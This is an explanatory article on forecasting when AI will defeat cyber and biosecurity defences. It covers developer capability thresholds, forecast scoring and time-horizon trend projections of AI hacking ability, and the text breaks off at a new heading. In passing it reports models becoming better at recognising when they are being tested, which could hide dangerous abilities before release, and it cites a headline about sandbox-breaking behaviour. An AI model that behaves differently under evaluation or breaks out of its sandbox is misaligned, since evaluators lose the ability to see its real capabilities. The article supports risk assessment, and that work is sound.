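# Forecasting when AI will be able to defeat security measures: methods and track record

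## What is being forecast, and how would anyone know it had happened?

Forecasts of when artificial intelligence will defeat security measures give dates, or probabilities over dates, for when AI will have abilities that existing defences were not built to withstand. Governments, AI companies and independent researchers make them. Some forecasts extend a trend in test results, some come from expert surveys or standing panels of forecasters, and some start from a description of an attacker and work out how much AI would have to contribute to make that attacker dangerous. Most of the abilities are in computer security (finding flaws in software, exploiting them, carrying out an intrusion from start to finish) or in biology, where the worry is that AI could guide a novice through work that used to take years of training.

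Every such forecast has to state what an AI system will be able to do. This is usually called a capability milestone, and it has to be defined precisely enough that people could agree on whether it has happened. Getting people to agree is much harder than naming the capability.

### What a defence takes for granted

Most security measures make an attack slower, more expensive or more difficult than most attackers will tolerate, but very few make it impossible. Most measures therefore rely on assumptions about what attackers can do, how fast and at what cost. People rarely write these assumptions down, because they have held for so long that people no longer notice them.

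Patching is the clearest case. When a software flaw becomes public, the people installing the repair race against the people writing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. An organisation that allows itself three weeks to test and install an update is assuming that skilled people will need a while to write an exploit, or that few of them will bother. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid review by the US advisory body, says AI can reduce the steps and time attackers need for reconnaissance, finding flaws and deceiving staff. Installing patches does not speed up to match, because several teams have to coordinate and a hasty update can break the system it was supposed to protect.

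A clerk who pays an invoice because the director phoned to ask for it relies on a different assumption, that a familiar voice is hard to copy. That assumption no longer holds when software can imitate voices cheaply. It is hard to say how far this has already gone. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies, found many documented cases of AI-generated content in scams and fraud but little systematic data on how common or serious they are.

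Another barrier is the scarcity of laboratory skill, which helps protect the world from biological weapons. Few people can do the practical work, whatever they have read. Nobody designed this barrier as a safeguard, and it can't be patched if it fails. Here a forecaster has to estimate uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with AI than with the tools they had before.

### A score, a working attack, a harm

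A headline that AI can now "hack" might refer to any of three events, and forecasters make mistakes when they predict one event but judge the forecast by whether another happened.

The most frequent event is a score on a test, such as a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the contestant breaks into practice systems to retrieve hidden pieces of text. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that a year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 software flaws that were already public. Such scores are precise, easy to repeat and well suited to forecasting questions.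 But the rediscovery test uses only flaws that somebody had already found, so that it can be graded, and it includes no defender trying to stop the attack.

Saying that an AI can succeed against defended real systems is a stronger claim, because those systems have current software, monitoring, and staff who respond when something looks wrong. OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model of June 2026, as better at finding and fixing flaws than at reliably completing unaided attacks on hardened targets, in a passage quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said in a statement printed by Help Net Security that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled its predecessor's results in scanning campaigns on the Firefox browser. Firefox is real code in everyday use, so this goes well beyond a benchmark, but finding flaws with the maker's help is still not breaking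 in. The scanning also made Firefox a harder target, because each round, Grinstead said, had left fewer and subtler bugs to find.

Observed harm means that people were hurt or lost money and that AI was a cause. An attempt does not qualify. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports Anthropic's September 2026 statement that it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development. This is evidence about who might try to cause harm, and perhaps about how well the company's monitoring works, but it would not count as harm in a forecasting question about casualties.

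The dates of these events can lie years apart. In computer attacks, the big jump on OpenAI's capture-the-flag exercise came between August and November 2025, but OpenAI did not judge until 1 September 2026 that one of its models could exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems. For large-scale harm, the best available date is itself a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of the institute's standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in past tournaments), conducted between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The survey asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Assuming such an event happens by 2050, both groups gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2035.

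So "AI can carry out cyberattacks" could be dated to 2025, 2026 or 2035, and all three dates could be correct. The comparison is a little loose, because the panel's question covered AI-driven disasters of every kind, but cyberattacks were one of the two sources that forecasters named most often, along with errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. The date also depends heavily on how much damage counts. AI-assisted attacks may already have done enough harm to meet a lower bar. Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses by AI companies which indicate that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in their operations.

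Harm may not immediately follow a new capability. Attackers need a motive and access to the system, and defenders may fix the flaw first. Anthropic, for example, sells its most capable models in two forms: Fable, which has strict safeguards and is open to everyone, and Mythos, which has looser safeguards and goes mainly to vetted organisations. The delay varies, and impersonation fraud shows that harm can spread before any developer announces a milestone. Readers who treat a test score as a prediction of imminent disaster will find the forecasters alarmist. It is at least as easy, and probably more harmful, to mistake a quiet year for proof that the capability is missing.

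### The thresholds that developers publish

The nearest thing the field has to official milestones comes from the companies that build the systems. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, first published in December 2023, sets out how the company tracks abilities that could lead to severe harm in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in AI's capacity to improve itself. A later revision reduced its levels to two. A model at "High" could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one at "Critical" could open new routes. Each level requires the company to have particular safeguards in place, so declaring that a model has reached one has consequences within the company as well as being news.

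OpenAI has rated models High in the two fields that matter most here, biological risk and cybersecurity. It gave ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, a High rating for biological risk. In December 2025 the company said it would plan as though each new model might reach High in cybersecurity, and by the following summer it was assessing its models at that level, including GPT-5.6 Sol. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, reported that the model had reached Critical, a designation no earlier OpenAI model had received. This means the company believes that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them against a wide range of well-defended targets, without human guidance.

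Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the technical report released with the models on 1 September, explains the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model meets CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It meets CB-2 if it could functionally replace rare expert talent, which Anthropic regards as the limiting factor in developing new weapons. The thresholds make the earlier assumption about scarce skill explicit, at two levels of expertise. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 met CB-1 but not CB-2. It reached the same conclusion on CB-2 for Mythos 5.2 in November.

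As of late 2026, the developers have declared that models reached High in biology, High and Critical in cybersecurity, and CB-1, but not CB-2. For several reasons, these declarations are uncertain evidence of when the capabilities arrived.

Anthropic made its decision on CB-2 without publishing a number that would settle the matter. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but complained that outsiders could not tell what result would have reversed it. He quotes Anthropic's report, in which graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce, without Mythos 5.2, what teams had produced with it in a trial of at most 16 hours. The equivalent figure for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model was 8.4 days, so Mythos 5.2 looks like a large step up. Yet no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the graders found the model poor at judging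 what was new and which technical details mattered. These results could support either verdict, and the report gives no rule for combining them.

A declaration can also reflect caution rather than a finding that a model has a capability. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Failing to rule out a capability is different from confirming it, but both trigger safeguards, and a careless question writer could count either as the forecast event. Less than a month separated the two for Astra, but the interval could be longer for other models, and a firm finding may never follow.

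The measurements behind these forecasts are also not very reliable. The National Academies found no widely accepted framework for evaluating what AI can do in cybersecurity. Bengio and colleagues add that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. During testing, Anthropic's latest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, produced more remarks about possibly being evaluated than any other recent Claude model, and the company acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict.

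Finally, the definitions can change. By 18 August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its framework after a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A forecaster who predicts that some model will reach "Critical" in 2028 needs to say which edition of the framework defines the term.

The question writer therefore faces a trade-off between clarity and relevance. "Will OpenAI designate a model Critical by a given date?" has a clear answer, but the answer depends on the company's caution and commercial position as well as on the model. "Will a model be able to break into well-protected systems unaided?" is closer to what a defender wants to know, but there may be no one to settle it.

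### Dates, probabilities and scores

In this field, a timeline is a forecast of when a milestone will be reached. It should be given as a spread of probability over dates, though people often quote a single year. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034.

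The years 2028, 2030 and 2034 are the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of that timeline, and the 50th percentile is also called the median. Half of the probability lies between 2028 and 2034, a quarter lies earlier, and a quarter lies later or on "never". The first two dates are two years apart and the last two are four years apart, a pattern that is common when an event could come soon but could also be delayed indefinitely. "Median" is also used in two ways here. The median date is the middle of one person's probability distribution, while the median expert is the person whose answer falls in the middle when the panel's answers are put in order. A panel can have a median date of 2030 even if hardly anyone on it expects 2030.

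A conditional forecast is a probability given on the assumption that some other stated event happens. The harm dates quoted earlier were of this kind, and it is easy to read them as saying more than they do. The median expert put the chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050 at 62%. Multiplying by the 50% for "by 2035, if it happens at all" gives

0.62 × 0.50 = 0.31,

or roughly a 31% chance of such an event by 2035. (Only roughly, because the product of two medians need not match what any one expert believes.) Without the condition, then, the experts' even-odds date falls some way after 2035.

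The panel also made forecasts that depend on the pace of AI progress. The median expert expects cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow through 2030, and $70 billion if it is rapid. The 2025 total was nearly $21 billion. At most one of these two forecasts can be tested, because progress cannot be both slow and rapid. The difference between them is also not purely the effect of AI, since a world with rapid progress would probably differ in other ways that affect crime.

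A forecast can be checked against events only if someone has written resolution criteria, the rules for deciding how the question came out. Many official warnings have none. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group of English-speaking countries, said of the cyber risks from AI, "The timeline is not years, it is months" (quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*). This is clear enough as a warning, but it can't be proved wrong as a forecast because the agencies didn't specify what would happen within those months.

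Given a rule and enough resolved questions, we can check whether a forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone has limited value. If three in ten questions of some type resolve "yes", a forecaster who answers 30% to every one is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which questions are more likely to resolve "yes".

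The Brier score also rewards telling the questions apart. It is the mean squared gap between forecasts and outcomes:

BS = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is always completely confident in the wrong answer scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

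Suppose that early in 2026 a forecaster gave an 80% chance that OpenAI would designate a model Critical in cybersecurity before the end of the year, and a 30% chance that Anthropic would judge that Mythos 5.2 had reached CB-2. In this example, the first event happened and the second did not.

- First question: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- Second question: (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09
- Brier score: (0.04 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.065

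If she had given the first question only 20%, its term would have been 0.64 and her score 0.365, worse than answering 50% to both. Squaring penalizes confident errors heavily. It also rewards her for reporting what she believes. If she believes an event has probability q but reports p, her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². The slope of that expression with respect to p is 2(p − q), which is zero only at p = q, so reporting a higher or lower probability than she believes makes her expected score worse.

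None of this works without the ones and zeros, and those come from the resolution criteria.

### How wording settled a case in June 2026

The first case that was hard to judge under the panel's question about restricted releases arose within days of the survey's close on 10 June 2026. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, while Mythos 5 went to trusted organisations. On 12 June the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, the letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could have access to the two models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everybody. The department withdrew the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy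 Alert, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that the event did not count, although an ordinary reader would surely say that a major government had restricted an AI model on security grounds. The question was about restricting a system's *release*, and these systems had already been released. If the same letter had arrived on 8 June, it would very likely have qualified.

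Whether the directive counts has a large effect on scores, even though the forecast and the events are the same either way. Suppose a panellist put 10% on such a restriction before the end of 2026. If the directive counts, that forecast contributes 0.81 to the panellist's Brier score. If it does not, and nothing else qualifies by then, the forecast contributes 0.01.

The rule does reflect a real distinction, though. Panellists who expected a late date had argued that governments usually regulate how a product is deployed and used, and leave the decision to publish it alone. A directive aimed at models already in use is more or less what they described, and under a looser rule they would have been marked wrong for an event that fitted their reasoning. But people who hear "50% by 2030" without the question's wording can mistake it for a forecast about government intervention in general.

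OpenAI's GPT-5.6 then raised a different problem, because the government intervened before the general release. On 26 June the company opened the model only to a small group of partners, whose participation it had shared with the government, and said it was doing so at the government's request. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary. But according to unnamed sources cited by Tom's Hardware, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had telephoned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and warned him against a public release without approval. When the wide launch went ahead in July, a source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it had the administration's green light. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted", and pointed to an executive order of 2 June that bars mandatory licensing of AI models. The release date cannot settle whether a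 government "restricts" a release when it makes a request and the company complies under an unknown degree of pressure. The institute said it would watch whether developments around GPT-5.6 met its criteria.

Another question's wording would have changed how the same two events were classified. *Will a government mandate restrict access to an OpenAI or xAI model*, written by a user of the prediction market Manifold, covers models already released as well as those awaiting release, so the timing that disqualified the June directive would not matter. But it applies only to OpenAI and to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which excludes Anthropic's case. Under its terms, a government body must also *legally require* the restriction, and the White House and the unnamed sources disagree about whether that happened with GPT-5.6.

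## How are dates projected from test results?

Forecasters can project a date by finding a trend in past test results and extending it. Raw scores are hard to use this way because they stop at 100%, researchers keep replacing old tests with harder ones, and 40% on one test has no fixed relation to 60% on another. Some researchers instead measure a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, which has no ceiling. Others estimate a model's general ability, project that forward, and then work out what score a model with that ability would get on a particular test.

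### Measuring a model by the length of its tasks

METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems, developed the measure based on task length. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) first collected 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. One of the shortest tasks, picking out the shell script from four file names, took three seconds, and the longest took up to 30 hours. The professionals had about five years' experience on average and spent more than 2,500 hours on the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeeded, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. The researchers used their own estimates for 21 tasks that had no human times.

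They then ran each model about eight times on each task and marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Models fail more often on longer tasks, and a logistic curve describes the decline:

p = σ(β × (ln h − ln L)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task, L is the task's length in human time, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability. The successes, failures and values of L come from the tests, and the researchers find the h and β that best fit these results. When L equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is 0.5, which is why h is the 50% horizon.

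Setting p to 0.8 and solving for L gives the 80% horizon:

L₈₀ = h × e^(−1.39/β)

The 1.39 is the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.2. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.86 completes 24-minute tasks 80% of the time, two-hour tasks half the time and eight-hour tasks about 23% of the time. Its success rate therefore falls gradually as tasks get longer, and it will complete some tasks well beyond its horizon. The fivefold gap between two hours and 24 minutes is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

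These horizons are measured by how long the tasks take humans. A model with a two-hour horizon may take a few minutes over the task, or much longer. Which success rate matters depends on the attacker. An attacker who can retry easily and unnoticed can accept a 50% success rate, but one who will trigger an alarm by failing needs a much higher rate.

The remaining step is to compare models released at different times. GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and o3, from 2025, reached 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line, which assumes exponential growth. The 50% horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days.

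The projection formula follows directly:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

H₀ is the horizon at the starting date, t is the time since then, d is the doubling time, and H(t) is the projected horizon. A forecaster who wants a date turns the formula round. The wait until the horizon reaches some target H is

t = d × log₂(H / H₀)

Some errors change the projected date only a little, because the date depends on the logarithm of the horizon. If every horizon is too long by a factor of ten, the date moves by log₂(10), or 3.3 doublings, which is about two years at seven months each. An error in the doubling time matters more when the projected date is far off, because the wait is proportional to the doubling time. The doubling time is better measured than the horizons themselves, because a batch of unusually easy tasks lengthens every model's horizon together, which shifts the trend line without changing its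 slope much.

Kwa and colleagues used the formula to estimate when AI would reach a horizon of one month (167 working hours). Their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. Starting from o3's own horizon of 110 minutes instead of the fitted line would have given roughly the end of 2028, because o3 was above the line. They warned that the interval left out most of their uncertainty. It covered noise in the tasks, runs and choice of models, but not the possibility that the trend would change or that the tasks were a poor guide to real work.

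### The trend in hacking tasks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has applied the method to hacking. Each task in its "narrow" cyber suite asks a model to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system, and the longest would take an expert 12 hours. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the 50% horizon at less than ten minutes in early 2023 and over an hour by mid-2025. It estimated, as of November 2025, that the horizon was doubling roughly every eight months. It described this doubling time as an upper bound, so progress might already have been faster.

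In February 2026, AISI lowered the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, using the 80% horizon and counting from late 2024, when developers began releasing "reasoning" models that work through a problem in steps before answering. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reported that two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had substantially exceeded both the eight-month and the 4.7-month trends. AISI did not give a new estimate, because it could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

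AISI acknowledges how much the estimates depend on its set-up. It had timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and there are few human timings for them. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. In its simulated networks, it allows up to 100 million and expects that more would help further. The cap makes models look weaker than they are, but without it they succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

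Lyptus Research, an AI safety group, ran a similar study with 291 tasks and ten offensive security professionals, who helped calibrate the time estimates. According to *Import AI 452*, a newsletter issue by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026), Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months for leading models since 2019 and 5.7 months for those since 2024. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, had 50% horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours, above both trend lines.

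| Source | Tasks | Success rate | Models from | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | Software | 50% | 2019 to 2025 | 6.8 months | 3.4 times |
| AISI, using METR's results | Software | 80% | late 2024 on | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | 50% | 2023 to 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | 80% | late 2024 on | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
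| Lyptus, in Clark | Hacking | 50% | 2019 on | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, in Clark | Hacking | 50% | 2024 on | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

For models since 2024, METR's data and estimates from AISI and Lyptus all give a doubling time of between four and six months. This agreement is somewhat reassuring because the three groups use different tasks. But they use the same method and test many of the same models, so a flaw in the method would affect all three results.

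The doubling times also agree much better than the horizons do. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when Lyptus gave it ten million tokens per task instead of two million. The larger budget alone added 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at Lyptus's recent rate. A forecaster who takes a starting horizon from one study and a target from another can easily be off by a year even before projecting forward.

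An earlier version of the work shows the same thing. In June 2025, Peters measured a 50% horizon of six minutes and a doubling time of about five months (Peters 2025, *extending cyber task horizons*). Those figures project to a horizon of about 18 minutes eight months later, when GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6 appeared, but Lyptus measured more than three hours. Peters had allowed the models only one attempt at each task, so the two figures don't show how much of the difference was progress.

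All these dates are for the leading models, whose developers can restrict who uses them. A defender may care more about when the same ability arrives in an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. Lyptus estimated that GLM-5, an open-weight model, was 5.7 months behind the leaders. AISI tested the later GLM-5.2 on 70 of its narrow tasks and found that it roughly matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which had come out four months earlier. If that gap holds, open-weight models will reach a given ability four to six months after the date projected for the leading models.

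### A projection that came true too early

AISI illustrates its method with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Suppose a forecaster had taken that model, released on 29 September 2025, as the starting point and asked when AI would reach a horizon of eight hours, about a working day. Eight hours is 480 minutes, so the number of doublings needed is

log₂(480 / 16) = log₂(30) = 4.9

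- At 8 months per doubling: 4.9 × 8 = 39 months, or the end of 2028
- At 4.7 months per doubling: 4.9 × 4.7 = 23 months, or the end of August 2027

By May 2026, less than eight months after Sonnet 4.5 came out, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed all six tasks of eight hours or more within the token cap on every attempt. GPT-5.5 had done so on five. The faster projection was about 15 months too late, and the slower one was more than two and a half years too late.

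A perfect record on six tasks is not quite the same as a measured eight-hour horizon, so the comparison needs some care. A model with a true success rate of 80% on each task would complete all six in a single round about a quarter of the time. Repeated successes make luck in individual runs an unlikely explanation, but the six tasks could happen to be easier for models than other tasks of similar length. AISI acknowledges that a larger sample might include long tasks that models find harder or easier.

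The choice of starting model is another weakness. Sonnet 4.5 may have been below the trend line, in which case the forecaster should have started from a longer horizon. That could explain only part of the miss, because a doubling time of 4.7 months would have given the right date only from a starting horizon of about 160 minutes, ten times AISI's figure.

Allowing for uncertainty about the doubling time does not make the forecast accurate either. AISI checked whether its estimate depended on any single model by leaving each one out in turn. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which gives waits of 20 to 25 months. The check shows that the line described past models well, but it could not show whether the next model would be on the line.

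### Projecting a score from general ability

The other method projects test scores without timing anyone. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicts a model's general ability from its release date, then uses that ability to predict its score on a particular test. It measures ability by the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and choose the one they prefer. As in chess, where the system comes from, a model's rating rises when it wins a comparison and falls when it loses.

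The method has two equations:

E = a + b × x

y = σ(m × E + n)

Here x is the release date, E is the Elo rating, y is the share of test tasks the model solves, and a, b, m and n are constants chosen to fit the data. The first equation is a straight line through the leading models. The second is an S-curve, which stays between 0 and 100% and flattens near both ends, and the researchers fit it to all the models with scores. Using Elo as an intermediate step helps when few models have been scored on a new test, because nearly all public models have an Elo rating and the first equation can therefore be fitted to far more data than the test alone would provide.

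Pimpale and colleagues tested six ways of predicting scores, using 38 older models and six established tests. They fitted each method to the earlier models, predicted the scores of the next batch, and repeated this as the data grew. The method that used Elo ratings had a typical error of about 9.5 percentage points on leading models, against 12.5 for predicting scores directly from the release date. A method that summarised ability from the models' other test scores did slightly better, at 8.2, but those scores were not available for every leading model. Some of the trial periods lasted only two months, so the trials show little about how accurate a forecast would be over a year or two.

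They then forecast scores on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level capture-the-flag tasks from four hacking competitions. They made two forecasts because a model's score depends on elicitation, the effort people put into the model's tools and instructions. For example, on the software test SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with their simple set-up and 62.2% with the best public one. They predicted that Cybench scores in January 2026 would be 55% with a simple set-up and 66% with the best public ones. With the best set-ups, they expected scores to reach 90% around December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029.

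Models reached the forecast scores sooner than predicted. TakeOverBench, a site that collects such results, lists Sonnet 4.5 at 55%, so a model released in September 2025 had already reached the lower forecast for January. AI World reports that Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 100% when allowed 30 attempts per task, and that Mythos Preview, which went to its first outside users in April 2026, then got 100% on the first attempt. Even if the results with 30 attempts are excluded, models passed 90% about eight months before the central forecast, at the very start of an interval that gave only a 2.5% chance to any earlier date.

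Pimpale and colleagues had warned that the new reasoning models might make their forecast too conservative. Almost all of their data came from models that had improved through more training, whereas reasoning models improve by doing more computation while answering. They identified this risk a year in advance but had no data from which to estimate its size.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) checks the same jump against a broader set of tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen hacking tests into a single index and drew a straight line through the leading models since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Seven months is a large miss, but the worked example from Sonnet 4.5 missed in the same direction by more than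 twice as much. I trust the index more on this point because it does not depend on one starting model or on six long tasks.

### Objections, and how well they hold up

Forecasts so far have all missed in the same direction, and the obvious explanation is that the trend has become steeper. Data from METR, AISI and Lyptus all show faster progress in recent models than over the whole period. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts METR's doubling time for models since 2024 at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. According to the same post, the acceleration could be an artefact of which tasks METR chose to measure.

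There is some evidence that it is real. Kwa and colleagues found that o3 was further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain, and changing the scoring method did not remove the effect. But they had only seven leading models from 2024 and 2025, and they put little confidence in a trend fitted to those alone. Using a longer period adds more models but averages over conditions that may no longer apply, while a shorter period is more current but has few data points. In the worked example, AISI's two estimates gave dates 16 months apart. A cautious forecaster would have published both, but both were too late.

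Part of the apparent acceleration may come from the method's assumption that every doubling of task length is an equal step in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, and rises steadily elsewhere. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. While the leading models are moving through the 2-to-30-minute range, their time horizon will seem to double very quickly even if their underlying ability is growing at a constant rate.

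Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes is in the middle of that stretch. If AISI's hacking tasks behave like METR's software tasks, which nobody has established, only the first of the five doublings in the worked example required almost no improvement in the model. The other four, at 4.7 months each, would still take about 19 months. The correction also suggests that a doubling time measured partly across the flat stretch is too short to use beyond it, which makes the speed of the actual advance harder to explain.

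Saturation is a more serious problem for future projections. To locate a model's horizon, researchers need tasks long enough for it to fail at. Mythos Preview did not fail at any of AISI's longest tasks, so a horizon of 20 hours and one of 100 hours would fit the results about equally well. Long tasks are also scarce in other fields. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles, where only three or four of the 50 problems were longer than the best models' horizons. The 90% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 1.77 to 9.25 hours. Even for this existing model, the range covers about six months of progress at the paper's doubling time of 75 days.

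Longer tasks are the natural remedy, but they are expensive because each one requires paying several experts for days of work. *BRIDGE* (2026) criticises METR's approach for tying every benchmark to its own human study, and proposes predicting human times from the performance of AI models. This would be much cheaper, but the measure of task length would then depend partly on the models being tested, which is a drawback if models and people find different tasks hard.

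Another complaint is that the tasks are too tidy. They have clear instructions and a definite end, and a computer can mark them automatically, whereas real intrusions are messier. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, works best on tidy tasks. To test the effect of messiness, Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 signs of it, such as novelty or an environment that changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both.

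If that result carries over to hacking, messiness delays the projected date by a fixed amount without changing the trend. If the horizon on messy tasks were a quarter of the horizon on tidy ones, the delay would be two doublings, or a little over nine months at AISI's rate of 4.7 months per doubling. The choice of people used to time the tasks can matter even more. In another of METR's experiments, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in a piece of software as its maintainers did. At seven months per doubling, switching from one group's times to the other's moves a projected date by 16 to 29 months.

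Tests of longer attacks fit the idea of a delay fairly well. The security firm Irregular runs CyScenarioBench, in which a model has to carry out an entire operation. GPT-5.3 Codex, which has a three-hour horizon on Lyptus's tasks, completed none of the scenarios. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* found that it did well on narrow, clearly defined tasks and worse when it had to coordinate work over a long period or make time-sensitive decisions. But Epoch AI lists Mythos Preview, released about two months after GPT-5.3 Codex, at 29.2% on the same test, and its successor Mythos 5, released in June 2026, at 36.7%.

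I find the objection about undefended targets the hardest to answer. AISI's narrow tasks have no defenders. The simulated networks it uses to test longer attacks are also small and undefended, and the model starts inside them. AISI says its evidence does not show how these abilities would translate to defended systems, or when AI will reach any particular threshold. Some newer tests are a little closer to real conditions. In ExploitBench, for example, models try to exploit flaws in the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser, with the standard protections switched on. Mythos Preview made some of its largest gains on this test. But those protections are fixed in advance, and no one is watching for the attack or changing the system in response.

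A fixed delay is also much less plausible here. Kwa and colleagues could compare tidy and messy tasks because both sets stayed the same while the models improved. Defended systems change as the models do, partly because defenders use the same models to find and repair flaws, as Mozilla has with Firefox. The time horizon against defended systems could take longer than 4.7 months to double, or could even shrink for a while after a round of repairs. AISI is adding active defences to its tests, which would at least give forecasters a first data point.

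## How are dates obtained from experts and forecasting panels?

Forecasters can extend a trend only if somebody has measured it. Nobody has a long run of results for AI systems attacking well-defended networks, and no test shows how quickly criminals will adopt a new capability or how much damage they will do with it. Forecasters therefore ask people for their judgment on these questions. This is called expert elicitation when it follows a structured procedure, which sets who answers, whether they see one another's answers, and whether anyone later checks how accurate they were.

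### Ways of asking

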